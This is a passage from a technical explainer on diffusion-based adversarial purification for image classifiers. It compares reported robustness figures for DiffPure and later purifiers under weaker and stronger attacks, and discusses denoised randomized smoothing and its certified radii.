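DiffPure's first results were better than those of adversarial training. With a standard WideResNet-28-10, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.6% under attacks of up to 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network without extra data. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, its accuracy was 40.9% at 4/255, compared with 37.9% for adversarial training.

DiffPure also seemed to protect against several kinds of attack. A network trained against per-pixel attacks had 49% accuracy under those attacks, 19% under Euclidean attacks and 5% under attacks that slightly warp the image. With DiffPure, the accuracies were 70%, 71% and 55%. The off-manifold account predicts this generality, because moving an input back to the manifold should work however the attack moved it off.

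In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) questioned the attacks behind such figures. Attacking the purifier and the classifier together requires a gradient through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues had saved memory with a method that depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients directly through a shortened denoising process and averaged them over the purifier's random noise.

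The table compares earlier and later evaluations. The later figures for Defense-GAN and PixelDefend come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and Lee and Kim obtained the others. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that keeps the purified image close to its input.

| Defence | Data and budget | Earlier accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, budgets differ | 98.8% | 55% |
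| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.6% | 46.8% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.9% | 38.7% |

The ImageNet figure fell least, but the attack on ImageNet took only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10.

Some of DiffPure's apparent robustness came from randomness that made it hard to attack. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when the denoising steps added no fresh noise. Under the stronger attack and at the same initial noise level, Lee and Kim measured a much smaller gap, with 44.8% accuracy for a random sampler and 37.2% for one that is normally deterministic.

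Lee and Kim also developed a better purifier, which repeats the noising and denoising eight times with increasing noise. It scored 55.8% on CIFAR-10, below the 66.0% of an adversarially trained network of the same size. On ImageNet it scored 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training. Combining the two defences, by purifying images before an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, reduced the network's accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% with more noise. Nie and colleagues had reported that this combination improved accuracy, but they used the weaker attack.

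Purification undoes most perturbations that target the classifier alone. If the attacker computes gradients as though the purifier left images unchanged, DiffPure keeps 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% on clean images. An ordinary network without purification would score close to zero. This result fits the off-manifold account, but noise and denoising might weaken any small perturbation, on or off the manifold. A control experiment could apply perturbations of the same length along a known manifold, and these should survive purification if the account is right.

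Accuracy falls further, to 47%, when attackers choose perturbations with the purifier in mind. The purifier may have failed to return the input to the data manifold, in which case the off-manifold account could still be right. Or it may have returned a natural image that the classifier gets wrong or that belongs to another class, in which case leaving the manifold is not the whole cause. Accuracy alone can't show which happened, so researchers would have to check whether the purified images are natural and what their correct labels are.

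### Results from 2025 and 2026

Nguyen and colleagues add more noise than earlier purifiers and use a correction step to keep the purified image at a moderate distance from the input. They report 44.2% on ImageNet at 4/255, about two points above the previous best. Purifying an image takes about 1 second, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight-stage method.

*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures. Its method concentrates the noise in the image frequencies where adversarial perturbations are strongest, mainly those that carry fine detail, and uses CLIP as the classifier. It scored 92.2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 68.9% on ImageNet at 4/255. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, *CLIPure*, which purifies CLIP's embeddings instead of pixels, scored 90.0%.

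These higher figures should be tested with stronger attacks. Huang and colleagues measured 85.4% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, while Lee and Kim found 46.8%. CLIP may account for some of the difference, but Huang and colleagues also used weaker attacks. Their main figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that Lee and Kim had found less effective against DiffPure than gradient attacks averaged over the noise. Huang and colleagues ran an averaged attack too, but with 10 steps and 10 noise samples per step, whereas Lee and Kim had used 200 steps and 20 samples on CIFAR-10.

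The 44.2% on ImageNet was also measured with AutoAttack, but it is a more modest claim, close to the 42.2% that Lee and Kim found with averaged gradients. All of these recent figures come from the developers' own tests.

### Denoised smoothing

A defender can get a guarantee from purification by using it within randomized smoothing, denoising each noisy copy of the input before classifying it. The denoiser and the original classifier together serve as the base classifier, so the smoothing certificate applies, even against an attacker who knows the denoiser.

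In the running example with σ = 0.5, the best denoiser raises the tilted classifier's certified radius at (1, 0) from 0.05 to 1.0. It does this by moving x₂ almost exactly back to zero and x₁ towards the nearer cluster. Without retraining, the tilted classifier then matches the certified radius of a classifier that uses only the sign of x₁.

The certificate still requires no assumption about the data manifold. A poor denoiser gives a smaller radius or more wrong answers but does not invalidate the certificate.

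The guarantee is still hard to extend to the perturbation sizes in the experiments above. A change of 8 levels to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so at σ = 0.5 the winning class would need over 99.97% of the votes. Certification also requires many denoised copies. Nguyen and colleagues timed DiffPure at 4.1 seconds per ImageNet image, so denoising 100,000 copies that way would take nearly five days. Denoising each copy in a single step is much faster, but the results are blurrier and the classifier may label them less accurately.
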